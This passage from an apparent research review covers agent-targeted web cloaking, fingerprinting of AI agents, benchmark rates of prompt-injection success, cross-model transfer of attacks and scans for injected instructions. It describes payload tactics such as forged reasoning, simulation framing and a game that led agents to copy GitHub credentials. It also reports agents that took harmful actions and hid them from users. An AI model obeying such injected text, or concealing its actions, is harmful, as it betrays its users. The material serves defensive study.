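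The scanners' ClaudeBot User-Agent header matched the real one character for character, but the other signals revealed the forgery. None of the 824 IP addresses was in the ranges that the crawlers' companies publish, and all the requests had the same HTTP fingerprint. Over 90 days, that fingerprint had appeared with more than 1,500 User-Agent headers, most of them naming ordinary browsers. One of the forged names, Google-Extended, appeared in 263,849 sessions, although it is a robots.txt label that no Google crawler sends in its User-Agent header.

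GreyNoise concludes that neither the name nor the fingerprint is enough on its own, and advises sites to allow a crawler only when its fingerprint and a published address agree. This works for fetchers and crawlers whose operators publish their addresses, but not for an agent on a user's own computer.

Impostors also use the names of consumer agents. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from Cequence, which sells bot protection. In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used agent. All of them were failed attempts to log in with stolen passwords. That was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries in the same week.

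If a site trusts the name these fakes give, it may let a password thief through. An attacker who trusts it will serve payloads to scripts that have no language model to read them, which wastes little but makes it harder to judge how well the trap is working.

Cequence also found a new stream of traffic at a telecoms company that began in September 2026, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent. It grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000 within three weeks. The visitors signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts, and their requests looked like those of an ordinary desktop browser.

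A browser update exposed the agent's traffic, which went from almost no use of the new version to about 98% in 48 hours. The company's human customers took about two weeks to adopt it. Probably only an operator updating a large group of hosted browsers would produce that pattern. It was visible only across many visits, so it could not have identified the first visitor to arrive after the update, and a small site might never get enough traffic to notice. Pogorelec doesn't name the agent, and the account rests on Cequence's analysis.

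### What commercial detectors say they recognise

Companies that sell detection make stronger claims than the research supports, but the claims are often narrower than they sound. Help Net Security's *Fingerprint enables enterprises to tell trusted AI agents apart from bots* reports that Fingerprint's product can detect, with "100% certainty", authorised agents from OpenAI, AWS AgentCore, Browserbase, Manus and Anchor Browser.

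According to its documentation, Fingerprint recognises signed agents by checking a cryptographic signature on their requests. A valid signature is strong evidence of who sent a request, so it is reasonable to claim near-certainty for these visitors. That claim does not indicate how many unsigned agents the product misses.

The company recognises unsigned agents from browser signals. It says it returns a provider, a name and a confidence level, but only for agents in its own directory. Some other automated browsers trigger a general warning with no name. Neither the documentation nor the announcement gives a miss rate or a false-alarm rate for unsigned agents. The documentation labels these agents "bad" because they haven't proved who they are, though it notes that they aren't necessarily malicious. A customer who blocked every visitor with that label could therefore turn away people's legitimate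 assistants.

Cequence's figures suggest that general bot scores can miss many unauthorised login attempts. At one consumer brand, the company's behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million such attempts in 31 days, about 82% of which had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. Cequence sells behavioural analysis, so it has an interest in this comparison. The traffic was also not necessarily from AI agents.

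### Keeping a classifier up to date

Agents can change quickly. In about four weeks of test visits, Fayolle and colleagues encountered three versions of Browser Use and ten versions of the browser it ran in. Over their four-month study, they noticed changes in several tools. Wang and colleagues found most of the commercial agents stable, but ChatGPT Agent produced several browser fingerprints over time, which they attribute to changes in its implementation.

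An update may break a classifier that relies on the browser's version number without affecting one that relies on how an agent clicks. Kang and colleagues expect MARK to lose accuracy as agents and models change. But none of the three framework studies trained a classifier on one version of an agent and tested it on the next, so the rate of decline is unknown.

Retraining takes seconds, so the main cost is collecting new recordings. Lugoloobi and colleagues spent $2,890 on 5,250 visits, or about 55 cents each. They found that fewer than a third of the training recordings were enough to approach the best accuracy. That would be about 175 visits per model, costing roughly $100. The most expensive models would cost more, and the attacker would have to pay again for each framework. This is well above the cost of adding a model to CAPTA's multiple-choice test, but still cheap for a criminal business.

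Labour may be a bigger obstacle than money. Fayolle and colleagues had to monitor the hosted agents by hand because those products had no interface suited to their automated tests. Wang and colleagues automated the clicks and typing needed to start each agent, but could not get this to work for Claude on their Linux computer. Covering many commercial products means repeating this sort of work whenever one of them changes.

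Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that a site could avoid some of the cost by retraining continuously on its real visitors. However, those visits don't come with reliable labels. Even after recording thousands of visits by a new agent, a site may not know which model controlled it unless the agent gives a name that the site can verify. To check the classifier, the site would still need recordings of agents it runs itself, because it knows which models those agents use.

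## What does an attacker gain by tailoring the page to the agent?

Tailoring a page to the agent can help an attacker in two ways. It can hide the attack, because people and scanners get the ordinary page and only agents get the payload. It can also make the attack more effective, because the attacker can choose a payload that works especially well on the visiting agent. These gains have to justify the money and labour needed to keep a classifier up to date.

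The number of successful attacks is the number of agents that visit before someone finds the trap and has it removed, multiplied by the share of them on which the payload works. Tailoring the page can raise both. If the site shows the payload only to agents, people are less likely to notice it, so the trap stays up longer and more agents visit. If the site also fits the payload to the agent's framework or model, it works on a larger share of them, but identifying the framework or model is harder than telling agents from people.

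Researchers have shown directly that tailoring a page to the agent can conceal an attack, although nobody knows how much longer a cloaked trap survives than an uncloaked one. The evidence that tailoring also makes attacks more effective is indirect and comes mostly from tests of how often the same attacks succeed on different models.

### One trap for three models

Zychlinski tested the documentation trick on an internal website, using Cursor, a coding tool that can run commands on its user's computer. The page that required a private key also included the command to reveal it, which should have made the page look more suspicious. The attack succeeded with all three models tested in Cursor: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

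One payload worked on models from three companies, so knowing which model was visiting would not have helped the attacker. The test shows that an attacker can conceal a payload, but not that tailoring it to a particular model makes it more effective. The evidence is also thin, because Zychlinski gives no number of attempts and reports no test against security scanners, and all three models date from 2025.

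JFrog's *New Invisible Attack Creates Parallel Poisoned Web Only for AI Agents*, which summarizes the work, notes that the agent can't detect the switch because it receives only one version of the page.

The payload suited its setting, since a request for a key is not out of place on a site for programmers. A site owner knows what each page is about and can guess why an agent has come, so they can tailor a payload in this way without fingerprinting the agent.

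### False information instead of instructions

A payload can also be a false statement that the agent treats as true. *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), by the AI security company SPLX, describes two demonstrations. In one, SPLX made a website for a fictional designer. People saw an ordinary portfolio, while visitors whose User-Agent header named an AI product got a profile full of invented failures and ethical violations. Atlas and other AI tools repeated the false profile, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity flagged a problem.

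In the other demonstration, SPLX put five fictional résumés online and asked Atlas to rank the candidates for a job. One candidate's page had a cloaked version with grander titles and achievements. The candidate scored 88 out of 100 and came first with that version, but scored 26 and came last with the version people saw.

SPLX supplied the human versions as downloaded files, so both the text and the delivery method changed. The other four scores were the same both times, which suggests the delivery method made no difference. But SPLX reports only one ranking for each version, and a language model's scores often vary from run to run.

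CyberScoop's *OpenAI’s Atlas browser — and others — can be tricked by manipulated web content* describes the visitors in these tests as the AI products' crawlers, so the header check might miss Atlas when it operates its own browser window. CyberScoop suggests that attackers could use the method for smear campaigns or to show shopping agents false prices.

Ivan Vlahov of SPLX told CyberScoop that this deception can go unnoticed even if the user checks. Someone who doubts the agent's answer and follows the link will see the normal page, and may conclude that the model made up the claim.

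### An agent can still give the attack away

Cloaking hides the page, but the agent may mention what it did there. A public competition run by the security company Gray Swan measured how often this happens. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent had an ordinary task, and the attacker wrote one piece of the content it would read, such as an email, a file or an advertisement on a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply.

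Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those cases its reply also passed the concealment test. When Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, took the harmful action, its reply passed only about a quarter of the time. An attacker who wants to keep a trap running therefore needs a payload that also affects what the agent tells its user.

### How much do models differ?

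The success rate in the competition, counting only attacks that met all the conditions, ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success rates also differ among newer models. The table gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic used in its July 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

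| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% |

A hostile page usually gets one chance with each visitor, so the one-attempt figures are more relevant. On those, GPT-5.6 Sol was about 15 times as vulnerable as Claude Opus 5. With fifteen attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once 20.0% of the time. That is below the 38% expected from independent attempts with a 3.1% chance each, probably because some scenarios were much harder than others.

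OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than Sol, but gives no figure. Companies' results for their own models are also hard to compare. VentureBeat contrasts OpenAI's score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, which measures resistance to known attacks, with Anthropic's 31.5% for a browser agent. Anthropic's figure is how often attacks succeeded without safeguards when the attacker adapted to the model's responses.

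### Does the best payload change with the model?

Tailoring the page to the agent helps an attacker only if different payloads work best on different models. Even if one model were more vulnerable than another to every attack, the same payload could still be the best choice for both.

Two tests that rank the same Claude models differently provide some evidence of this. One is the Gray Swan benchmark, for which The Decoder reports the Fable 5 result. The other is in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. In the second test, professional attackers wrote payloads for 110 web environments while testing them on Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic then tried the same payloads on newer models, ten times in each environment.

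| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts | Anthropic's browser test, success within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 6.4% (7 of 110) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 16.4% (18 of 110) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 1.8% (2 of 110) |

Sonnet 5 was the most vulnerable of the three in one test and the least vulnerable in the other. The tests differ in both task and attack, so either could explain the reversal.

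The browser test also weakly suggests that attacks work best on models closely related to the one they were written for. When a safety filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as related to hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in 11% of the 1,100 attempts, which accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. About one in six attempts succeeded when the older model took over, compared with fewer than one in 100 when it did not.

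Opus 4.8's rate may be high because it is the next version after the model used to write the attacks, because it is a weaker model in general, or because the flagged attempts contained stronger attacks. Whatever the cause, a site could identify the product correctly and still be wrong about which model reads the payload.

All these browser results are for models without Anthropic's safeguards. With the strongest safeguards on, one of 4,400 attack attempts across four models succeeded. At that rate, an attacker would gain almost nothing by picking the best payload from the same set, although the attackers had not written these payloads to get past the safeguards.

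Models may also be vulnerable to different kinds of deception. The clearest sign that a payload can suit a particular model comes from Ye and colleagues' experiments, in which forged reasoning imitated the target model's style. Dziemian and colleagues found that forged reasoning was among the most successful strategies against OpenAI's models, Claude models and open-weight models. The GPT and Claude models were also susceptible to fake formatting that imitated the boundaries between parts of their input, while open-weight models had other weaknesses.

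When the researchers reran successful attacks on other models, those with forged reasoning worked 27% of the time, compared with about 30% for the three best strategies. They suggest that models expect reasoning in different formats. If so, using the wrong format lowered the success rate only slightly.

Which strategies worked depended more on the agent's job. Dziemian and colleagues listed the three most successful strategies for each job (tool use, coding and operating a screen), and only one strategy appeared on more than one list. It might therefore help an attacker more to know that the visitor is a coding agent than to know which company made its model.

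### Attacks that carry over

Dziemian and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer between models by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all 13 models and two others. (Three models that could not read images, and a fourth version without extended reasoning, got a slightly smaller set.) The success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model.

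An attack's success rate on other models depended heavily on which model it had already worked against. The 44 attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models.

An attack often failed when repeated, even on the model it had originally worked against. For several models, strong and weak, attacks that had worked once worked again 50% of the time or somewhat more. An attack that first worked on Opus 4.5 could therefore succeed about as often on a weaker model as the attacks people had written for that model. An attacker who has such a payload can send it to every agent and has little need to know which model is visiting.

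But such payloads are hard to find. In the main rounds of the competition, people beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. An attacker without such a payload might use attribution to target only the vulnerable models. This would also help hide the attack, since a model that resists the payload may warn its user.

The transfer rates are probably higher than an ordinary attacker would get. Competitors could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, and they knew the agent's conversation and the exact action they had to make it take. An attacker running a website has much less information. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred between models in an earlier Gray Swan competition.

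Some payloads needed hardly any tailoring. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 successful attacks, across 21 scenarios and nine models, built on one template that told the agent it was inside a simulation.

### One trick for six browsers

A similar pretence worked on real products. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a June 2026 finding by the security company LayerX, which tested ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Chrome extension. The researchers asked each agent to win a game on a web page that rewarded wrong answers to simple sums. The last step sent the agent to the user's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, to copy login details into the game. All six did so without objecting that this broke their safety rules.

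LayerX's page wasn't cloaked and did not need to know which product was visiting, which is good evidence that not every product needs its own payload. LayerX reports that the trick worked on each product but not how often, so the products may not have been equally vulnerable. The conditions also differed somewhat from a chance visit, because the user had asked the agent to play.

The companies' responses may have made the products less alike. LayerX told them about the trick between October 2025 and January 2026. LayerX lists the problem as fixed in Atlas, while Anthropic's attempted fix for the Chrome extension failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the other three companies did not reply. An attacker reusing the trick would now have a reason to recognise Atlas and show it something else. Product attribution, which is easier than model attribution, might be enough for that.

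### When does tailoring pay?

An invented example shows how accurate attribution has to be. Two agents, X and Y, visit a site equally often. The attacker has two payloads:

| | Success on X | Success on Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload A for everyone | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| Payload B for everyone | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| The better payload for each | 20% | 10% | 15% |

Without attribution, the attacker's best choice is to send A to everyone, for an average of 11%. Perfect attribution raises this to 15%. A wrong guess sends each agent the payload that works on it only 2% of the time, so if the attacker guesses right with probability a, the average success rate is

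15a + 2(1 − a) = 2 + 13a percent.

With 75% accuracy, that comes to 11.75%, barely better than the 11% from sending A to everyone. The two strategies break even when 2 + 13a = 11, where the accuracy a is 9/13, or about 69%.

More generally, let S be the success rate of the best single payload, T the rate with perfect tailoring and W the rate when every guess is wrong. Tailoring then pays if

a > (S − W) ÷ (T − W).

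The closer the best single payload comes to perfect tailoring, the more accurate the attribution has to be. If A had worked on 8% of Y's visits, its average would have been 14%, W would have been 5%, and the break-even accuracy would have been 90%.

An attacker whose classifier gives a reliable confidence for each visit can do a little better. In the original example, a sensible attacker would send B only when the classifier is more than 69% sure that the visitor is Y, and A otherwise. The attacker can then expect to do at least as well as by always sending A, even if the classifier is poor overall.

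An attacker who waits for the dozens of events that Lugoloobi and colleagues needed to recognise a model also risks losing agents that leave early. In the example with 75% accuracy, the whole gain disappears if just over 6% of agents leave before the attacker serves the payload. Recognising a hosted product from its first request avoids this delay.

The attacker could also put both payloads on the same page. If they worked independently, at least one would succeed on 21.6% of X's visits and 11.8% of Y's, for an average of 16.7%. That is better than perfect tailoring and requires no attribution. In practice, the payloads might interfere with each other, or two suspicious passages might make the agent more cautious. But the combined page could lose almost 30% of its success rate and still match tailoring with 75% accuracy.

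This considerably weakens the case for tailoring. The case is strongest when payloads can't share a page, for example because each needs the whole page to look a certain way, or because a failed payload makes the agent raise an alarm.

The percentages in this example are invented because there appears to be no published experiment that fingerprints agents, serves each one a payload chosen for its model, and measures the gain over a single payload. Zychlinski's test did not identify the model behind each agent, while Lugoloobi and colleagues' study identified the models but did not go on to serve them payloads. In Gray Swan's competition, the attackers could choose their targets, so they did not have to identify them from their behaviour.

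### Running up an agent's costs

A hostile page can harm an agent's user without making the agent do anything forbidden. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that a site could give an agent confusing navigation, repetitive content or material that triggers long reasoning, so that it uses more tokens, the units of text that model companies charge for. They cite an earlier attack called OverThink, which planted decoy problems in web content to make reasoning models use more tokens. They did not test a version of the attack aimed at particular agents.

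The attack works without a hidden command, so training a model to ignore instructions in web pages may not prevent it. The user pays for the attack if the product charges by the token, while the company pays if it charges a flat subscription.

Lugoloobi and colleagues paid 55 cents a visit for externally hosted models. At that price, a site that tripled the cost of 1,000 visits would cost its victims an extra $1,100, but the attacker would receive none of it. The likely motive is therefore to hurt a competitor or discourage agents from coming back. Victims could cap the loss by limiting the agent's steps or spending.

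Identifying the model behind an agent could help an attacker target the most expensive models, or choose problems that a particular model tends to think about for a long time. This isn't essential, since a confusing site would probably waste any agent's time. Distinguishing agents from people matters more, because the site has to stay usable for people.

### Misleading only one model

A site could also give false information to one model while treating all other agents normally. A shop might show inflated prices to a rival company's shopping agent. Lugoloobi and colleagues consider this especially dangerous because an auditor who checks the site with a different model may see nothing wrong. They also expect some sites to block particular models, for reasons such as cost or competition.

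Here, identifying the agent's model helps the attacker hide the false page. The page might work equally well on every model, but it is harder to find if only one model is shown it. Putting several payloads on the same page would not hide it, so the objection to tailoring a page to make the attack more effective does not apply.

The protection depends on the classifier's accuracy. Suppose 14 models each visit 100 times, and the classifier catches 75% of the target's visits and is right 75% of the time when it names the target. The target then receives the false page 75 times, and the other 13 models receive it 25 times in total, or about twice each on average. If the errors were spread evenly, an auditor using one of those other models would have an 86% chance of receiving the false page at least once in 100 visits.

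The attacker could make this less likely by requiring stronger evidence before serving the tailored page, but would then miss more of the target's visits. The auditor would have to notice two odd copies among 98 normal ones, which would be difficult on a shopping site where prices change all the time.

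## Do websites already serve agents different pages?

Yes, but the most common difference is that the site blocks the agent. In October 2026, about a fifth of popular sites blocked requests identified as ChatGPT-User but accepted otherwise identical requests identified as Chrome. Text written only for AI systems was rare. The clearest example is TIME magazine, which sells advertisements that it shows to AI crawlers but not to people. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of criminals using an agent-only page, although the surveys so far would have missed many kinds of trap.

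### Separating deliberate differences from ordinary change

Many pages change from minute to minute for reasons unrelated to cloaking. When Chen and colleagues compared the text of two Chrome visits made within a minute or two of each other, 7.2% of sites appeared to treat the visits differently. The same crude comparison flagged 7.7% to 8.9% of sites when visits used AI names, so it could hardly distinguish cloaking from ordinary change.

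Their measurement system, PARALLAX, corrects for this in five steps:

1. Fetch a page as Chrome.
2. Fetch it under 15 other identities in random order, with a second Chrome visit at a random point among them. The identities include AI fetchers and crawlers, Googlebot, Firefox and a made-up research bot.
3. Fetch it as Chrome a third time. All 18 requests come from one program that imitates Chrome's connection, so almost the only thing that changes is the User-Agent header.
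4. Measure how much each copy differs from the first and last Chrome copies, beyond the difference between those two.
5. Set the thresholds so that the Chrome visit in the middle would trigger a false alarm on no more than 1% of sites.

Because the middle visit's position is random, any change in the page over those two minutes is as likely to affect that visit as any other. The false-alarm rate should therefore hold for every identity that a site treats like a browser.

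PARALLAX uses two measures of difference. For the first, it breaks each text into overlapping runs of five words. If A and B are the sets of runs in two copies, the distance between the copies is

δ(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|,

which is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with no run in common. Let R₁ and R₂ be the first and last Chrome copies and P the copy received under another name. The displacement of P is

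Δ = min[δ(R₁, P), δ(R₂, P)] − δ(R₁, R₂).

Suppose a rotating list of headlines puts the two Chrome copies 0.10 apart, and the agent's copy is 0.40 from the nearer one. The displacement is then 0.30, above the threshold of 0.05.

A sentence added to a long page would barely change that figure, so the second measure counts the words in sentences that neither Chrome copy contains and subtracts the words the page normally gains between visits. The threshold is only 8 to 16 words or word fragments, depending on how much the page tends to change.

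To find out how much PARALLAX misses, the researchers built 1,480 test pages from 40 articles. Some pages removed or replaced text for AI names, and others added visible or hidden text. PARALLAX found 97% of the changes and raised no false alarms on unmodified pages. With displacement alone, it would have found 25%. It did worst on very small deletions, finding 42%. The planted instructions to AI systems used the kinds of phrases the detector looks for, so it would probably miss more of the instructions on real sites.

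### Results from 4,705 popular sites

Chen and colleagues started from the 10,000 most popular domains in the Tranco ranking. They excluded the many that host no ordinary page, refuse even Chrome, or duplicate another site, which left 4,705 sites. They tested up to three pages on each. The table gives results from a university network.

| Name the visitor gave | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered a page |
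|---|---|---|
| Chrome (the middle visit) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Made-up research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% | 4.1% |

Most of the alterations give little cause for suspicion, because they were shorter or differently built pages that sites sent to any visitor that wasn't a browser, including the made-up bot. The share of sites that altered pages for visitors using AI names was only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points higher than the share that did so for that bot. In many of the remaining cases, the browser's copy needed scripts to display the text, and the site had prepared a copy with the text already in place for crawlers it recognised.

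When the researchers fetched the flagged pages again four or five days later, 98.6% of the refusals of AI names and 90% of the alterations recurred. By contrast, only five of the 41 pages flagged by mistake for the middle Chrome visit were flagged again.

Smaller sites were less likely to refuse on-demand fetchers. In a sample of 2,047 sites ranked between 10,000 and one million, 7.8% to 10.9% refused each of the three AI fetchers, though about a fifth refused training crawlers.

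### Most refusals are aimed at impostors

Few popular sites want to block Google's real crawler, so those that refused the fake Googlebot had probably checked its address and recognized it as an impostor. This may also explain why so many sites refused the AI names in the table, which were all false too.

The researchers tested this explanation with Anthropic's real fetcher, which sends the name Claude-User from an address that Anthropic publishes. They used it to request 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it, and it received 77% of them. It did not retrieve another 14% for reasons of its own, such as a robots.txt rule, and sites blocked only 2%. The 21% refusal rate for ChatGPT-User is therefore best read as the rate for someone who uses that name without proof. OpenAI's real fetcher is probably refused less often, although the researchers tested only Anthropic's.

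A developer who builds an agent on an open framework has no published address range, and sites are more likely to refuse the agent if it identifies itself as AI. Of the refusals under AI names, 61% disappeared when the same program called itself Chrome from the university network, and 69% disappeared when it did so from a home connection. In most of the other cases, the site blocked the program itself, regardless of its name. About a tenth of the sites that admitted a full browser refused a simple download client even when it called itself Chrome. Signed identity would give small developers another way to prove who they are.

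About 49% of the sites were behind Cloudflare or Akamai, and these sites accounted for 75% of the refusals. The two companies appear to apply different rules. Sites behind Akamai refused the made-up bot 32% of the time and ChatGPT-User 45% of the time, which looks like a general policy on bots. Sites behind Cloudflare refused the made-up bot only 0.9% of the time but ChatGPT-User 27% of the time, so their rule evidently applies to known names. Of the refusals of fetchers, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt file didn't disallow them.

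A refusal is visible to the agent, unlike an altered page, but it can still mislead the user. Chen and colleagues had six open-weight models answer questions from the pages they had collected, and a seventh model judged whether the answers would give a user materially different information. When a model had only the block page, the share of pages with materially different answers was 83 to 100 percentage points higher than ordinary variation would explain. For pages with text removed, the share was 61 to 78 points higher.

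### Text that only AI systems received

The researchers also searched the altered pages for text addressed to AI systems. A language model marked passages on 177 sites, mostly block notices and sign-in prompts. The researchers checked these by hand and found four sites that addressed AI systems in text that browsers didn't receive. Two had documentation for coding agents, one had a note to AI readers at the top of its documentation, and one, a news publisher, had sponsored copy.

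None of the four was an attack. If the 4,705 sites were a random sample, finding no hostile ones would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 600 per million. But the sample wasn't random, and hostile sites are probably less common among the most popular domains than elsewhere.

Much more text written for AI systems is public than is served only to agents. The researchers' list of suspicious phrases matched text on 77 sites, and 76 of them sent the same text to browsers. About 17% of the domains that returned a page also publish an llms.txt file, which is meant to guide language models around a site. About 70 of these files contain instructions on how to describe the site, which pages to prefer over outside sources, or which products to recommend.

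Such requests have a modest effect. When Chen and colleagues left a site's request in the material the six models read, 56.9% of answers agreed with it, compared with 50.0% when they removed it. Warning the models that the material was untrusted lowered both figures but barely narrowed the gap, from 6.9 points to 6.7. Nothing about these requests suggested an attack, and many are probably accurate.

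Some sites also offer a Markdown copy, a plain-text version with simple formatting marks. On 19 sites, this copy contained text addressed to AI systems, and on three, the text was written to steer them. One company's copy included instructions for assistants on how to describe the company and which categories to leave it out of. Anyone can request these copies, so they are easier to inspect than a page that changes depending on the visitor.

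### TIME's advertisements for AI crawlers

Chen and colleagues don't name the news publisher, but they match it to a case first reported on July 30, 2026, in Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, which included interviews with both companies involved. TIME had begun converting its pages to Markdown in June with Mobian, an advertising technology company, and had since started placing ads in the Markdown pages. Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute were among the first buyers. Mobian's chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, told Digiday that influencing an AI system might matter more than influencing a person, because a change in what ChatGPT says about a brand could reach all of its users.

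Two software developers then found out how the arrangement worked. For *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, Schmalbach (2026) requested one health article repeatedly from the same machine, changing only the User-Agent header. Chrome, Safari and Googlebot each got a page of about 303,000 bytes, while ClaudeBot, PerplexityBot and OAI-SearchBot got identical Markdown copies of 13,409 bytes. The health article had no advertisement, but the Markdown copy of TIME's list of the best inventions of 2025 contained a long set of questions and answers about Ally Bank, which the version for people did not mention.

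Lane ran a similar test two days earlier and found advertisements on about a quarter of the pages (*How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, 2026). Each advertisement came before the article and made up 41% to 70% of the file. The advertisements included several questions a person might ask a chatbot when choosing a bank, such as which online banks charge no fees at cash machines.

The two accounts differ on who receives the pages. Schmalbach found that TIME refused GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, and concluded that the magazine was choosing bot by bot. Lane got the same refusals at first with the command-line tool cURL, but when he sent the same names from a Python program, TIME supplied the Markdown. He ruled out differences in the headers and attributed the refusals to cURL's TLS fingerprint. The fingerprint can't be the whole explanation, because TIME accepted cURL requests under some other AI names,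 so the rule probably combines the name with the fingerprint. Schmalbach's refusals may well have had the same cause. An auditor who tests with only one program can easily mistake a response to that program for the site's policy on a bot.

MarTech's *Time's AI-only ads may be marketing's next frontier* reports that The Register, a technology news site, replicated the basic finding. In October, PARALLAX received the agent version under every AI name on all three of the publisher's pages it sampled. The publisher's own statements and several separate tests agree, making this the best-documented case of a website showing AI systems something it withholds from people.

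TIME lets about 70 AI agents access these pages. Every advertisement begins with a label that calls it sponsored and names the advertiser. The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026) reports that Perplexity, which licenses TIME's journalism, still called the format deceptive. TIME's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, denies this and says Perplexity's crawlers have not slowed down.

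Lane raises a practical objection to relying on the label. AI search systems often cut a page into short passages and retrieve only the relevant ones. A passage from the middle of the advertisement would carry TIME's name as its source but no label, and the reader of the resulting answer would not see the original page.

The effect on AI answers is uncertain. Digiday noted that nobody knew whether models treated the advertisements differently from journalism. Howard told The Media Copilot that some articles get more visits from AI services than citations, and inferred that the models must be storing what they read. But TIME cannot see every chatbot answer, and missed citations would produce the same pattern.

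TIME's page works like an agent honeypot without the attack. It contains no instructions for the agent, and TIME discussed it openly with the press. But a hostile site could use the same mechanism. The Media Copilot reports that a company called Oasy is building a similar product for other publishers.

### Scans for injected instructions

Other researchers have searched for hostile text directly, mostly in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects billions of web pages a month. In these scans they see only one copy of each page, so they can find instructions aimed at AI but cannot tell whether people got a different version.

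In April 2026, Google described a search of several monthly snapshots of the web, each with two to three billion pages. It searched for known prompt-injection phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and then checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. The real injections were mainly pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, requests to add context to summaries, and attempts to keep AI agents away. Google also found a small number that tried to steal data and several that tried to delete files on the user's machine. It judged these attacks crude, and many seemed to be experiments.

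Google's malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no totals, so that could mean a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, do give totals. They searched 1.2 billion pages from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases and validated the matches, partly by hand and partly in groups. In Common Crawl they found 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines, brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts. (A host is roughly one website.)

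| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |

An instruction can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption, promotion and extraction as offensive, and these make up more than half of the instructions. But most of the disruptive ones are just commands to produce nonsense, such as random numbers. There are only 2,042 hosts in all, so at least 1,617 must appear in both of the first two rows. Most of the sites that tried to disrupt AI systems were therefore also trying to protect their data, and many of their owners were probably trying to spoil the work of scrapers.

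Plainly dangerous instructions make up about 1% of the total. The disruption row includes 157 instructions, on 24 hosts, to run harmful commands such as deleting a database. The other 13 are attempts at extraction.

The instructions also rarely worked. For 100 of them, the researchers converted the page to four formats and asked 13 models to summarize each version. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models reading plain text followed it in 8% of runs, while closed commercial models did so in 0.6% of runs across all formats. The models had no tools, so the test doesn't show what an agent would have done.

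A third scan covered HTTP response headers, the technical lines that a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, scanned the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 collection, for Signals Corps, a company that sells security software for agents. Of the 7,959 sites with a header aimed at AI, 7,271 only pointed to another resource, usually an llms.txt file. Thirty sites tried to inject instructions, and 22 of those were pranks, which leaves at most eight with a more serious purpose. A week later, Signals Corps reported two injection attempts among the llms.txt files of 113,457 sites.

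Khodayari and colleagues counted 1,640 hosts with instructions in their headers, far more than the thirty sites in the later study, but most of those hosts came from targeted searches of Censys and Shodan. In Common Crawl, they found 179 hosts whose operators had added instructions of any kind, in a sample several times larger than the later study's.

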